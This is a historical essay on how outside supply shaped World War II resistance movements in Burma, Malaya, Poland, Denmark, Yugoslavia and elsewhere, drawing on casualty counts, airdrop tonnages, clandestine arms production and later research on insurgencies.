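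Coulombe lists 5,447 Japanese as "known" killed, an estimated 10,000 wounded and 64 captured. One of the detachment's groups counted a Japanese soldier as dead only if someone saw his body or saw him fall after being shot. This rule could still overcount deaths, because a man who fell might be wounded or taking cover, and two guerrillas firing at the same man could each report him.

The same people also miscounted live Japanese troops. Peers found that Kachin agents at first reported about three times the real number, then overcorrected after training and reported about a third of it. Their figures became reliable only in the winter of 1944–45, when the detachment had already claimed nearly 2,000 Japanese killed.

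The table also lists 11,225 Japanese killed and 885 wounded in air strikes that the detachment guided. Bombing normally wounds more people than it kills, so the death toll is probably an estimate based on the targets. The detachment's own losses are uncertain too. Sacquety gives about 200 dead for the whole war, which cannot be right if more than 300 died in the last three months.

### The Karens in 1945

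SOE tried something similar with the Karens, who lived in the hills along the Thai border and in the Irrawaddy delta. Its officers had begun organising them as irregular soldiers before the Japanese arrived. According to Burma Star Memorial's *Personal Stories*, the British told the Karens in 1942 to hide their weapons and wait. One officer, Hugh Seagrim, stayed behind with them.

In February 1943 SOE parachuted in a team of Karens to find Seagrim, but it could not quickly send them a radio. SOE in Burma (2020) reports that in June SOE had one serviceable aircraft for Burma, and its planners hoped at best for a single flight to deliver the radio by August. Two British officers followed at the end of the year. The Japanese surrounded their camp and killed both.

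SOE returned to the same hills in February 1945 with Operation Character. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconquest of Burma 1944–45* reports that about 110 British officers and sergeants, with over 100 men from Burma, mobilised as many as 12,000 Karens. Aircraft dropped some 3,000 weapons, about one for every four Karens, so the rest must have used guns they had hidden or captured, or gone without. SOE in Burma's *Finding Forgotten Allies* (2020) divides the recruits into mobile guerrillas, called levies, and home guards, who protected their own villages.

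The Karens had been friendly in 1943 too, so goodwill cannot explain why the result was different in 1945. By then SOE had enough aircraft, and the British 14th Army was driving south towards Rangoon. The Karen levies waited until the army told them to attack, then helped stop the Japanese from regrouping ahead of its advance.

In July about 50,000 Japanese trapped in southern Burma tried to break out to the east. SOE in Burma's *Rewarding Rebuilding Force 136 Recognition of Sacrifice and Heroism* (2021) gives Force 136's final count for Operation Character as 11,874 Japanese killed. Colin Mackenzie, the head of Force 136, expected the number of levies killed to be about 400. One officer called the fighting a "turkey shoot". The Japanese were retreating through country the levies knew, which makes a ratio of about thirty to one easier to believe. The army accepted that SOE had killed more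 Japanese that month than its own troops had. The total is still best treated as a rough figure, because nobody could have counted every body in those hills.

SOE in Burma (2022) quotes a British officer in the area who heard that the Japanese had killed over 200 men, women and children in an Indian village for helping SOE, and had pushed some of them down a well alive.

### The army that changed sides

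The Burmans, the majority people of the central plains, had less reason to welcome the British. The colonial army had recruited few of them, and the government had used Karens to put down Burman rebellions in the 1930s. In 1941 the Japanese gave thirty nationalists, including Aung San, military training abroad. They returned with the Japanese invasion, leading a Burma Independence Army. Under the occupation this became the Burma National Army, a regular force of at least 11,000 men. By August 1944 Aung San was secretly working with communists and socialists against the Japanese.

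Force 136 wanted to support Aung San, but many former politicians and policemen from colonial Burma were appalled. SOE in Burma's *Recruiting the Natives* (2016) summarises their objection that SOE was proposing to arm traitors who had committed a crime against the Crown. He was at the top of a blacklist kept by the military administration that would govern the recaptured country. The former head of the Rangoon police opposed the plan completely, but the exiled governor, Sir Reginald Dorman-Smith, thought Britain should begin a new relationship with the nationalists, based on trust.

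Lord Louis Mountbatten, the supreme Allied commander in South-East Asia, and General William Slim of the 14th Army sided with SOE. SOE in Burma (2017) describes how Jedburgh teams who had finished their work in Europe parachuted in with Burmese agents to contact, train and arm the nationalists. On 27 March 1945 the Burma National Army turned against the Japanese.

Critics of arming Aung San's men were right that they had fought for Japan and wanted the British to leave. Britain was also arming both Karens and Burmans that spring, despite their long history of conflict. But the Burmese army already had Japanese weapons, so refusing it British ones would not have disarmed it, and the 14th Army might then have faced a second hostile force on its advance to Rangoon. As with Tito, Britain was giving arms and recognition to a movement it had not created and could not expect to control after the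 war.

### Malaya's guerrillas before the drops

Malaya's largest resistance force, known by 1943 as the Malayan People's Anti-Japanese Army (MPAJA), fought for three years with almost no outside supply. Retreating troops left weapons and ammunition behind as the Japanese drove the British down the peninsula in the ten weeks before Singapore fell in February 1942. The force's Communist-led guerrillas, most of them ethnic Chinese, collected these from the battlefields and took them into the jungle.

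SOE had helped a little at the start. It trained 150 Chinese guerrilla leaders and sent them behind Japanese lines before Singapore fell, according to the National Archives of Singapore's *Plans for Malaya and Siam* (1945). It then lost touch with them. The Malayan Communist Party kept the guerrilla bands together, and their camps sheltered British soldiers who had missed the evacuation.

John Davis, a former police officer in Malaya, landed there by Dutch submarine in May 1943 because no Allied aircraft could then fly to Malaya and back. He brought five Chinese Nationalist agents, whom Force 136 had found through Lim Bo Seng, a Singapore Chinese with contacts in Chongqing, the Nationalist capital. In September they met Chin Peng, the communists' liaison officer and later their party's leader.

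National Library Board (2005) dates the agreement between Force 136 and the Malayan guerrillas to 1 January 1944. The Allies would supply weapons, training, money and medicine. In return, the guerrillas would cooperate against the Japanese and help restore British control after a Japanese surrender. The two sides made the agreement possible by putting off the main problem, which was what Britain would do about the communists later.

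### Thirteen months without a radio link

Davis could not tell his headquarters what he had promised. His transmitter, hidden near the coast, weighed 450 pounds, fifteen times as much as the usual SOE set in France. He could have moved it only by bullock cart, past the Japanese. From February 1944, five attempts to meet his party by submarine also failed, and headquarters gave up after the Japanese attacked the last one.

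In March one agent mistook a Japanese submarine for the Allied one. He escaped, but the Japanese caught two of his assistants, whose information led to the arrest of Force 136's agents in the towns. Lim Bo Seng died in prison in June without talking. In May the Japanese had raided the main jungle camp just as agents were fetching the transmitter. The party set it up in a new camp but had no suitable generator until someone built one out of bicycle parts. In February 1945 the party contacted headquarters by radio.

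During that year Force 136 depended on the guerrillas, who guarded and sheltered its officers and received almost nothing in return. Headquarters knew so little that it needed a party landed further south in late 1944 to confirm that guerrillas were still fighting in Johore.

The MPAJA raided and ambushed throughout this period, but it could not easily replace the ammunition it fired. Because it relied on abandoned weapons, it had good reason to fight in small actions and save its strength, especially if its leaders also expected a struggle for power after the war. The Kachins, by contrast, could fire everything they had for ten minutes because an aircraft would bring more ammunition.

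### Late supply and an early surrender

By 1945 long-range bombers could reach Malaya, and Force 136 could direct them if it had a working radio. At a second meeting on 17 March, the guerrillas accepted British officers in each of their regiments, who would be responsible for training and tactical decisions. By the Japanese surrender in August, 371 Force 136 personnel had entered Malaya, including 134 Gurkhas. That was one for every eight or nine guerrillas they armed, compared with about one for every 37 in Detachment 101.

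The National Library Board estimates that between 2,800 and 3,500 fighters were armed by the time Japan surrendered. According to Military Wiki, 2,000 weapons were sent in the last months, so some of these fighters may have carried older guns. Estimates of the MPAJA's full strength range from 6,500 to about 10,000, so Force 136 had armed somewhere between a quarter and just over half of it.

| | Detachment 101's guerrillas | MPAJA |
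|---|---|---|
| Before large-scale supply | Six bases with small groups, end of 1943 | An army across Malaya with salvaged weapons |
| After supply | About 10,000, early 1945 | 6,500 to 10,000, of whom Force 136 armed 2,800 to 3,500 |
| Food and pay | Largely from aircraft | Largely from inside Malaya until 1945 |
| Main fighting | Sustained campaigns beside Allied armies | Raids and ambushes |

The National Library Board says that the weapons and training greatly improved the MPAJA's military effectiveness. They probably did, but this was never tested, because Japan surrendered while the guerrillas were still preparing to cut Japanese supply lines during a planned British invasion.

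### Weapons handed in and weapons hidden

The MPAJA moved from the jungle into the towns to compete for political power. Force 136, which had just armed the guerrillas, now had to disarm them. After two months of negotiation, Davis and Chin Peng reached a compromise under which each guerrilla would receive $350 for handing in a weapon (National Library Board, 2004). The army disbanded on 1 December 1945.

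The British paid guerrillas from a list supplied by the Communist Party, so they could disarm only the people the party named. A man with two guns could also hand in the worse one. *Malayan Emergency* reports that many guerrillas kept secret stockpiles in the jungle. The party also had a parallel force that stayed armed after the handover, and many of its weapons had been "bought" from retreating Japanese, according to Liberation's *The Special Operations Executive in Malaya review*. Even if the British had recovered every gun they had airdropped, the communists would therefore still have had an armed force.

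Kenneison (2017), in *The Special Operations Executive in Malaya*, finds that before the handover the MPAJA destroyed a rival, a small guerrilla-run state in the north whose leaders were allied with the Chinese Nationalists. She thinks this, together with the weapons the communists got from SOE, clearly showed their long-term ambitions. Yet SOE's officers did not convey the danger in the reports they wrote just after the war.

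The Kachin force broke up when Detachment 101 stopped paying and supplying it, but the Malayan communists kept their party, their jungle camps and some of their weapons. In 1948 they revived their army and fought the British for twelve years.

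## Poland, Denmark and Yugoslavia: captured, bought and homemade weapons

Malaya's guerrillas fought for three years mainly with weapons that a beaten army had left behind. The Polish Home Army, which answered to the Polish government in exile, also started with a defeated army's weapons. It grew much larger than the French maquis, but was so far from any Allied airfield that it had to find or make most of its weapons itself.

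### The Home Army's strength and supplies

SOE knew this army mainly through Polish offices in London, as Bines explains in *The Polish Country Section of the Special Operations Executive 1940-1946* (2008). SOE's estimates of how many of the army's members had weapons varied widely.

| Date | Estimated strength | Members with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1943 | 130,000, with about as many in reserve | 130,000 with "hand weapons" |
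| Autumn 1943 | Up to 300,000 | 30,000 to 40,000 with small arms |
| May 1944 | About 350,000 | 60,000 to 70,000 fully armed; most others had at least a pistol or grenade |

The fall between the first two rows probably comes from a stricter definition of "armed", since nothing suggests that the Home Army lost 90,000 weapons that year. The strength figures are rough too. The May 1944 figure came from counting 6,500 platoons, assuming an average of 50 men in each, and allowing for new recruits near the eastern front.

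By the autumn of 1943 SOE had sent Poland about 80 tons of stores, a sixth of what France had received by then. About 30 tons were weapons, another 30 were explosives, and 10 were propaganda. Harold Perkins, who ran SOE's Polish section, reported that SOE had armed 30,000 to 40,000 men there. This cannot be right, because 30 tons of weapons comes to about two pounds per man, and an empty Sten gun weighs about seven. Most of the guns must have come from inside Poland.

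Aircraft flying to Poland from England had to cross a long stretch of German-held territory and return the same night. Four of the 11 that set out on the night of 14 September 1943 did not return, nor did six of the 22 that flew in October. The RAF then moved the flights to the Mediterranean, where the weather around Tunis allowed only two flights in two months. Brindisi, in southern Italy, was a better base, but it was still about 1,300 kilometres from Warsaw, according to British Poles' *Operation Wildhorn I*.

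SOE's planners expected each successful flight to Poland in early 1944 to deliver about one ton. A fully loaded Carpetbagger bomber carried about three tons from England, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Flights to Poland were also far more dangerous than flights to Yugoslavia. In 1944 the Allies lost 48 aircraft delivering 362 tons to Poland, or one for every seven and a half tons, though this includes the heavy losses of the Warsaw rising. They lost 18 aircraft in the whole Yugoslav airlift, or one for every 900 tons.

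The Home Army's commander wanted 600 flights for the 1943–44 season, but Gubbins offered at most 300 by April. In May the British chiefs of staff concluded that airdrops could not support a general rising and that the Poles should concentrate on sabotage. Bines judges that SOE was responsible for only a small part of the Polish resistance's effectiveness, but he rejects one historian's verdict that SOE did "little good and much harm", because hardly anyone else helped the Poles.

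### Old stocks, purchases and thefts

Polish soldiers hid weapons as the German and Soviet armies overran their country in September 1939. *Selected aspects of undercover production of explosives and explosive devices in 1939-1945* (Sałaciński, 2018) records that the Home Army's stores held 43,154 grenades and over five million rounds of ammunition from that campaign. By comparison, SOE planned to fly in 950,000 rounds between January and April 1944.

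Because of poor storage, only 30 per cent of the old stocks of weapons and explosive devices still worked at the end of the war. If the same was true of the ammunition, about 1.5 million rounds were usable, or roughly four for each of the 350,000 members.

The Home Army also bought weapons from German soldiers and from the Romanians, Italians, Hungarians and Slovaks serving alongside them. It bought more from gangs that specialised in robbing trains. These sources are much harder to measure. Sałaciński counts 136 grenades bought from soldiers and 493 captured in 1943 and 1944 by disarming Germans or fighting them. Both counts are probably incomplete, but they suggest that small purchases and captures brought in little. Bulk thefts could bring in much more, as when the Home Army took a whole railway wagon of TNT at Kielce in 1944.

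Poles who bought pistols from German soldiers may still have depended on London for the money to pay for them. SOE sent Poland more than ten million dollars in banknotes in 1944, as well as gold and Polish currency. Bines does not say how much of this was spent on weapons. Cash was a more efficient cargo than guns on a flight that could carry only a ton.

### Grenades and submachine guns from Polish workshops

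None of these sources was enough, so the Home Army set up its own arms industry. The output figures below come from Stolarski's *Produkcja uzbrojenia i materiałów wybuchowych przez Armię Krajową w latach 1939–1945*, a short study of that industry. Some of the totals include production during the 1944 rising.

| Product | Approximate output |
|---|---|
| Hand grenades | 400,000 |
| Cheddite, an explosive once common in blasting work | 65,000 kg |
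| Flamethrowers | 900 |
| Copies of the Sten | 1,000 |
| Błyskawica submachine guns | 700 |
| Cartridges assembled from stolen parts | Over 500,000 |

Grenades were the workshops' most successful product. The two main types were the Filipinka, which exploded on impact, and the Sidolówka, which had a time fuse. According to Military History Now's *Home Made Arsenal* (2020), the Sidolówka was named for its resemblance to a bottle of Sidol, a household cleaner. The workshops made about thirty times as many grenades as the 13,000 that SOE planned to deliver in the first four months of 1944.

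Even so, recruitment outpaced the supply of grenades. In February 1944 the Kraków district had over 40,000 grenades for 17,400 soldiers, or more than two each. By the middle of the year it had about as many grenades for 90,000 soldiers, or fewer than one for every two.

The workshops also made about twice as much cheddite, by weight, as the plastic explosive that reached Poland by air. They could buy the main ingredient on the legal market, often with forged vouchers, and in Kraków in 1943 the Home Army bought 15,000 kilograms of this ingredient. But cheddite detonates at less than half the speed of TNT, so it was less suitable for cutting steel than plastic explosive, which came only from the Allies.

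Guns were much harder to make. A dozen or so workshops copied the Sten, which was simple and fired the same 9 mm cartridge as German submachine guns. Three engineers designed the Błyskawica ("lightning"), which the firearms writer Leszek Erenfeicht calls the first truly mass-produced Polish submachine gun. Small Arms Defense Journal says that only the Sten copies made across Europe could match its numbers. Other Polish designs hardly got beyond the prototype stage. Military History Now counts 13 Bechowiec guns and fewer than 40 KIS guns.

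The Home Army made about 1,700 submachine guns in total. SOE expected six aircraft to deliver 1,900 Stens and Brens in four months, if the weather allowed 72 successful flights. A few bombers could therefore match the gun output of the whole clandestine industry, although the workshops supplied far more grenades than the bombers did.

The Home Army's secret workshops assembled cartridges from parts that Polish workers smuggled out of German-run factories in Skarżysko-Kamienna and Częstochowa. If all 500,000 rounds had gone to the homemade submachine guns, each gun would have had about 300, as many as SOE packed with a single Sten.

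About 255 people staffed the two main production departments and the technical research bureau, fewer than one per thousand Home Army members. Several of the leaders had run the arms industry before the war. Witold Gokieli, who headed the larger department, had held senior posts in state arms factories, including the one at Skarżysko-Kamienna. Britain also contributed some skills, since 27 of the 316 Polish agents parachuted into Poland had trained in making explosives.

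### Danish guns, Swedish guns and a Danish radio

Denmark had no comparable store of hidden weapons. It surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940. Its government kept working under German supervision until August 1943, and its police for another year. On SOE's first drop there, in December 1941, Carl Johan Bruhn, the leader of the two-man team, fell to his death, and the police found his body and the team's equipment the next morning.

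Danish resisters later built Stens in small workshops at Søborg and Holte, near Copenhagen. The guns went to BOPA and Holger Danske, the two best known sabotage groups. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, the makers cut new rifling into old barrels and either got the magazines from British airdrops or smuggled them from Sweden. A gun made in Denmark could still depend on parts from abroad. The workshops probably made hundreds of guns rather than thousands.

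Sweden was only a few miles away across the Øresund, the strait east of Copenhagen. Danes bought submachine guns there and smuggled them home by boat. The Swedish government also lent the Danish legation 25 million kroner to train and arm a brigade of exiles. Almost 5,000 Danes joined and carried Swedish rifles. The brigade was a useful reserve, but it did not cross the strait until 5 May 1945, after the Germans in Denmark had surrendered.

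SOE deliveries were a separate source and came mostly late in the war. American flights to Denmark, like those to Norway, began on a significant scale only at the end of 1944. A photograph from March 1945 shows resisters on the island of Lolland unpacking a container of American carbines, which no Danish workshop could have made.

The most original Danish equipment was a radio designed by Lorens Duus Hansen, an engineer at Bang & Olufsen. He thought the sets SOE dropped were too big and heavy to carry through a town without attracting attention. His reliable transmitter was the size of a telephone book, and resisters named it after one. He also persuaded London to accept operators who already lived in Denmark. They did not need parachute training or a false identity, so the network could replace lost operators without waiting for a flight.

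He worked with Edith Bonnesen, who had written for an underground newspaper. Aspects of History's *The Woman Who Built Denmark's SOE Wireless Network* reports that she was arrested three times in 1942 and got away each time with the help of Danish policemen. Resisters in Poland could not expect such help from the authorities, and Danes lost most of it when the Germans broke up their police force in September 1944.

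Duus Hansen's Danish-made sets ended Denmark's dependence on radios from Britain, but his operators still relied on SOE for codes, a timetable and somebody in England to listen.

### Yugoslavia: a factory, captured arms and Italy's surrender

In late September 1941 the Yugoslav Partisans took Užice, a town in western Serbia with a pre-war arms factory, and ran the factory openly for about two months. Yugoslav accounts commonly put its output at around 16,000 rifles and more than two million cartridges. These figures come from the winning side and are hard to check, but even a quarter as many rifles would be more than twice the number of submachine guns the Home Army made.

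The Partisans could produce on this scale because they held the town, but they could not hold it for long. On 22 November an explosion in the vaults that housed the factory killed about a hundred people. A week later German troops retook Užice. The Partisans carried away what they could but lost the machines.

After that they relied mostly on capturing weapons. This kept a movement going, but it was a hard way to expand, because an attack used up ammunition and lives and might bring in only a few rifles. Captured guns also came in several calibres, so a Partisan with an Italian rifle could not use the ammunition from a German one.

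Italy's surrender in September 1943 gave the Yugoslav Partisans far more weapons than they could have captured in ordinary fighting. They disarmed Italian troops along the Adriatic coast and emptied their depots, and some Italian units in Montenegro joined them. The Partisans claimed 220,000 fighters that November. Even if the true number was half that, Tito had more than 100,000 fighters five months before Allied deliveries became substantial.

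Captured weapons did not give the Partisans a way to evacuate their wounded, whom the Germans killed if they caught them. Allied aircraft flew about 19,000 people out of the Balkans between April 1944 and April 1945, including 4,102 wounded Partisans in August and September 1944 alone.

### Quantity, cost and risk

| Source | Quantity | Ammunition | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
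| Hidden army stocks | Large at first, then shrinking | Plentiful, but much of it spoiled | Storage and repair | Searches and informers |
| Purchase from soldiers | Small and irregular | Whatever the seller had | Cash, sometimes from abroad | The seller might report the buyer |
| Secret workshops | Many grenades, few guns | Stolen or imported | Skilled people and machine tools | Discovery or an accidental explosion |
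| Capture | Small, unless an army collapsed | Limited to what came with the guns | Lives | Battle losses and reprisals |
| A neutral neighbour | As much as its government allowed | Available with the guns | Money or a loan | The border crossing |
| Airdrops | Small in Poland, large in Yugoslavia by 1944 | Packed with the guns | Aircraft and crews | Radio detection and German patrols |

Ammunition was the main weakness of almost every local source of weapons. A rifle could last the whole war, but its cartridges had to be replaced, and making them took brass, powder, primers and precise machinery. The Malayan guerrillas had the same problem with the weapons they collected from battlefields. Airdrops avoided it because the packers could include the right cartridges for each gun.

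Getting weapons locally did not clearly reduce the risk of arrest. A reception committee needed a few hours to meet an aircraft, while a workshop stayed at the same address for months, making noise and taking in metal and chemicals. The Home Army ran five explosives works in Warsaw alone. Sałaciński points out that if the Germans found one, they might kill many people besides those who worked there.

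Supplies also had to travel between workshops. Four people in Lublin made grenades using detonator explosive from Milanówek, about 100 miles away. Each journey had to pass German checks, as did the radio parts and containers. But losing a workshop did not put the Germans in touch with the supplier of all the others, whereas losing SOE's radios in the Netherlands did.

### Dependence on luck and on the occupier

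The largest local supplies depended on events that no resistance movement could bring about. Poland had hidden ammunition because a regular army had just lost a war there. Danes could buy guns in Sweden because Germany had not invaded it, and because the Swedish government grew more helpful as Germany weakened. The Partisans in Yugoslavia and ELAS in Greece gained large supplies of weapons when Italy changed sides.

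Workshops depended less on luck, but they needed an industrial economy that the Germans kept running for their own purposes. The Home Army stole cartridge parts from factories that made ammunition for the German army, and bought chemicals that civilian firms still sold. Danish radio makers could find components because the country's radio industry was still working. The Dutch National Support Fund could also buy only what was for sale. The Kachins in the hills of northern Burma had no such industry to steal or buy from.

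Movements also gained more from luck if they were already organised. When Poland's army collapsed in 1939, the resistance barely existed, and soldiers buried weapons that would rust before anyone could use them. When Italy collapsed, the Partisans already had tens of thousands of fighters close to the Italian garrisons. In Split, on the Dalmatian coast, they had a little over two weeks to take what they wanted before German troops captured the city.

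## How far the size of resistance followed outside supply

The Polish Home Army had about 350,000 members in May 1944, but aircraft delivered only a few hundred tons of supplies to Poland during the war. Detachment 101's guerrillas in Burma received about four times as much and numbered about 10,000 at their peak. In most other countries, larger movements received more, but this doesn't prove that the deliveries made them large.

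### Eight countries compared

The weights in the table are in British tons of 2,240 pounds. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* uses short tons of 2,000 pounds, so converting its figures for Yugoslavia, Greece and Italy lowers them by about a tenth. An asterisk marks a weak estimate, and a dash means the figures are too patchy to use.

| Country | Tons by air | When most arrived | Strength before and after | Main local sources of arms | Pounds per fighter |
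|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10,500 | July–September 1944 | 41,000 maquisards in January 1944*; 47,800 in June, a third of them armed* | Few | 76 to 594* |
| Yugoslavia | 16,200 | From April 1944 | 220,000 Partisans claimed in November 1943*; no firm later count | Captured Italian and German weapons | 165* |
| Greece | 2,400* | March 1943 to late 1944 | Small bands in late 1942; 25,000 at the end of 1943* | An Italian division's weapons | 215* |
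| Italy | 5,800 | November 1944–May 1945 | A few thousand in autumn 1943*; 130,000 in April 1945* | Italian army weapons | 100* |
| Poland | 440* | 1944 | 130,000 members in early 1943*; 350,000 in May 1944, 60,000 to 70,000 of them fully armed* | Old army stocks, purchases, workshops | 15* |
| Norway | – | Winter of 1944–45 | – | – | – |
| Burma (Detachment 101) | At least 1,770* | June 1944–March 1945 | Small groups at six bases in late 1943; 10,000 in early 1945 | Few | At least 400* |
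| Malaya | –; about 2,000 weapons | 1945 | 6,500 to 10,000 at full strength*, of whom Force 136 armed 2,800 to 3,500 | Weapons left by British troops | – |

The Polish total is the 80 tons delivered by the autumn of 1943 plus 362 tons in 1944. The Burmese total covers only the six periods for which Sacquety gives weights. The Yugoslav figure leaves out supplies that came by sea, which the American history calls significant. There are counts of drops and boats for Norway, but no total weight.

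The figures per fighter depend heavily on who counts as a fighter. France had received about 4,240 tons by the end of June 1944, which comes to 594 pounds for each of the 16,000 maquisards whom Allied headquarters counted as armed, but only 76 pounds for each of the 125,000 people in Foot's most optimistic estimate. The Polish figure covers only fully armed members of the Home Army, and would be about 3 pounds if it covered everyone. The Polish figure also includes supplies that arrived after the Home Army's strength was estimated in May 1944.

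Weight per fighter is also a poor measure of what a movement achieved. Much of the weight in Burma was food. If rations made up 69 per cent of it, as they did of Detachment 101's reserve stocks in March 1945, each guerrilla received about 123 pounds of other supplies, not much more than an Italian partisan. The saboteurs at Vemork needed only a few pounds of explosive to stop heavy water production for five months. Timing also mattered, since a French group could do more with a ton of arms in May 1944 than in September. Weight per fighter also rises when fighters die or go home, so defeats can make a movement look better supplied.

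### Why supply and numbers rose together

Without Poland, the movements rank in nearly the same order by tonnage as by size. Yugoslavia leads on both measures, France and Italy follow, and Greece and Burma come last. But two other things could produce this pattern even if the deliveries had attracted no recruits.

The approach of the Allied armies was one factor that affected both outside supply and recruitment. As the armies advanced, they captured airfields closer to the resistance, such as Brindisi, and freed aircraft for supply flights. Their advance also convinced people that Germany or Japan would lose, which made joining a resistance movement look less hopeless.

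Sponsors also preferred movements that were already growing. The British gave the Partisans most of the available supplies only after their estimate of Tito's strength had more than tripled. In France, Allied headquarters asked for the mass daylight drops partly because 31,800 maquisards were already waiting for weapons.

A strong movement could also receive more supplies. Partly thanks to ammunition that had come by air, the Yugoslav Partisans held some valleys firmly enough for transport aircraft to land there with more arms. Allied aircraft used thirty-six landing grounds in Yugoslavia at various times, and one American transport group made 741 landings between April and October 1944, nearly all of them there.

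### Cases that separate the influences

Rival movements in the same country make a better comparison because they faced the same occupier and were about equally far from an Allied army. In Greece, ELAS remained much stronger than EDES after the British stopped arming ELAS in the autumn of 1943. ELAS had just acquired Italian weapons, which suggests that a movement could survive losing its sponsor if it had good local organisation and another source of weapons.

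In Italy, the number of partisans in arms fell by perhaps two-thirds or more in the winter of 1944–45, even though American deliveries had risen sharply. It recovered only in the spring, when people had other reasons to join. The extra supplies may still have kept the number from falling further.

The early French maquis and the Malayan guerrillas grew with little or no outside supply and no Allied army nearby. In France the forced labour draft drove men to join, and in Malaya the Communist Party held the bands together. Poland is a less clear example because the Red Army was approaching while the Home Army grew.

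Burma offers the best evidence that supply increased numbers. Detachment 101's force tripled after Stilwell, whose regular troops were stuck, ordered it to expand and provided the aircraft. Because the growth followed his order, this is better evidence than a case in which a sponsor sent more supplies to a movement that was already growing by itself. But some Kachins might have joined because the Allies were by then winning in northern Burma. The Karen case is harder to interpret, because the supply aircraft and the British army both arrived in 1945.

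The sunspot study of BBC reception in Italy comes closer to an experiment than any of these comparisons. Historians could do something similar for airdrops by comparing bands whose flights arrived with bands whose flights turned back because of cloud, though they would have to allow for the weather's effect on the fighting.

### Zhukov's study of occupied Belarus

Belarus had a large resistance movement that relied mainly on local resources. Zhukov (2016), in *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, puts the Soviet partisans there at 121,903 under arms at their peak, almost as many as in Italy in April 1945. Communist Party officials organised the first bands, using thousands of soldiers whom the German advance had cut off from the Red Army. Moscow sent some weapons and explosives but expected the population to provide nearly everything else. When donations were not enough, the partisans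 killed suspected collaborators and their families to make others cooperate.

Zhukov mainly studies the German army's outside supplies, not the partisans'. He argues that an occupier supplied by rail from home needs little from local people, so it loses little by massacring them. If the trains stop, the occupier has fewer means of attacking villages and needs local people to repair the track and provide food. He therefore expects attacks on supply lines to reduce reprisals and attacks on soldiers to increase them.

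To test this, Zhukov combined records of 8,526 villages that the Germans destroyed, the places and dates of 7,917 train derailments, and counts of the German garrisons that partisans destroyed. He compared 192 districts month by month, allowing for differences such as the Jewish share of the population and the distance to the front and to a railway station. In one version of the analysis, killings fell by 45 per cent in the month after partisans derailed trains in a district. They rose by 136 per cent in the month after partisans destroyed a garrison, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

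Partisans might have attacked trains mainly where the Germans were least able to retaliate. Zhukov therefore examined August 1943, when partisans derailed 1,286 trains in a campaign called Rail War. Moscow had chosen which sections of track to attack for their importance to the battle of Kursk, hundreds of kilometres to the east, without considering the danger to nearby villages. Zhukov matched 507 villages near derailments with 507 similar villages in the same districts that had no derailments nearby. Over the next three months, the villages near derailments averaged about seven fewer deaths and 28 fewer burned houses each, relative to the change in the other villages.

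The estimate of deaths may be too large. In the three months before the campaign, the Germans killed an average of about five people in each village near a derailment and one in each comparison village. Some of the later fall in deaths could be a return to more usual levels after a bad period, but the results for destroyed houses and the monthly comparisons make it unlikely that this explains all of it.

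German officers' statements also support the argument. After partisans wrecked the railway junction at Slavnoe in August 1942, Field Marshal von Kluge received orders to burn every village along a long stretch of the line. General Richert objected that the army needed the inhabitants to clear the track. Kluge persuaded his superiors to spare the villages, but the Germans still shot 100 people, some of whom had nothing to do with the attack.

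The study cannot show how much foreign weapons enlarged a resistance movement, but it suggests that the choice of target could greatly affect civilians. A sponsor could influence that choice by sending explosives for railway lines instead of guns for attacking garrisons.

Zhukov also cites research on later wars finding that rebels with foreign sponsors are more likely to harm civilians, because such rebels depend less on civilians. The wartime cases are mixed. Detachment 101's guerrillas had less need to take food from villagers because they received airdropped rice. The Belarusian partisans depended on local people and used terror to get supplies from them.

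### Research on later insurgencies

Researchers disagree about how much outside support helps insurgents. Reider's *External Support to Insurgencies* (2014) reviews earlier studies and argues that it is usually decisive. *The Arsenal Of Insurrection* (2018) also describes it as one of the most significant predictors of rebel victory. The same study finds that a rebel group's chance of receiving foreign aid rose over two centuries from about one in five to about four in five. If most groups now have a sponsor, having one cannot explain much of why some win and others lose.

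*Victory has a thousand fathers* compares 30 insurgencies and finds that a government's ability to cut off insurgents' "tangible support" was the best single predictor of whether it defeated them. But the term covers recruits, equipment and money, which can all come from inside the country. The Home Army's grenade workshops, for example, would count. The finding is therefore good evidence that insurgents need supplies, but weaker evidence that they need a foreign sponsor.

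In *Third-Party Insurgencies*, Lawrence (2016) found no correlation between the level of outside support and the outcome in 83 conflicts. Insurgents won 30 per cent of conflicts when their support was mainly local, 41 per cent when they had some outside support and 36 per cent when they had considerable outside support. Lawrence points out that insurgents with considerable support also lost more often than those who relied on local support. Their rates of winning and losing were both higher because none of the conflicts with considerable support ended without a clear winner. There were only 14 such conflicts, so a few different results would change the comparison.

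Organisation may explain why some groups both attract sponsors and fight large wars. *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (Rubin and Malone, 2024) used data on groups active between 1970 and 2012, including small ones that most earlier studies had left out. Groups with certain characteristics, such as a political wing or members with combat experience, were more likely to have a sponsor. Once these characteristics were taken into account, knowing whether a group had a sponsor did little to improve predictions of whether it would fight a civil war.

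This supports the suspicion that sponsors choose groups that would probably have grown anyway, but the data do not record whether the sponsor or the war came first. If sponsorship nearly always went to well-organised groups, it could also matter and still add little to the prediction. Rubin and Malone call the findings preliminary.

These studies have limited relevance to the Second World War because they are about who won or whether a civil war began, and regular armies decided most wartime outcomes. In later conflicts, aid to rebels also often led another state to help the government. American and South African support for the UNITA rebels in Angola, for example, brought Soviet and Cuban support to the other side. SOE and OSS had less reason to fear such a response because Germany and Japan were already fighting the Allies as hard as they could.

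### What supply did for a movement

Outsiders could start a movement, but it was difficult, and even Detachment 101 succeeded only among people who already welcomed it. In Belarus, partisan units sent in from elsewhere tended to avoid the population for fear of betrayal, and had to stop fighting when their supplies ran out, while local units could rely on relatives and old friends. Sponsors have occasionally done better since the war, as when Rhodesia and South Africa helped create the Renamo rebels in Mozambique.

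Outside supply could enlarge a movement that already had more volunteers than weapons, as in France in June 1944 and in Italy that autumn. Even then, deliveries more reliably increased the number of people able to fight than the number willing to. Membership of the Polish Home Army grew far beyond its supply of weapons.

What a movement needed to survive depended on its circumstances. The Malayan guerrillas lasted three years without deliveries, while Tito's army benefited greatly from flights that evacuated its wounded. Byman, Chalk and colleagues similarly conclude in *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* that some kinds of aid help insurgents survive a fierce government offensive or a loss of popular support, while others contribute much less.

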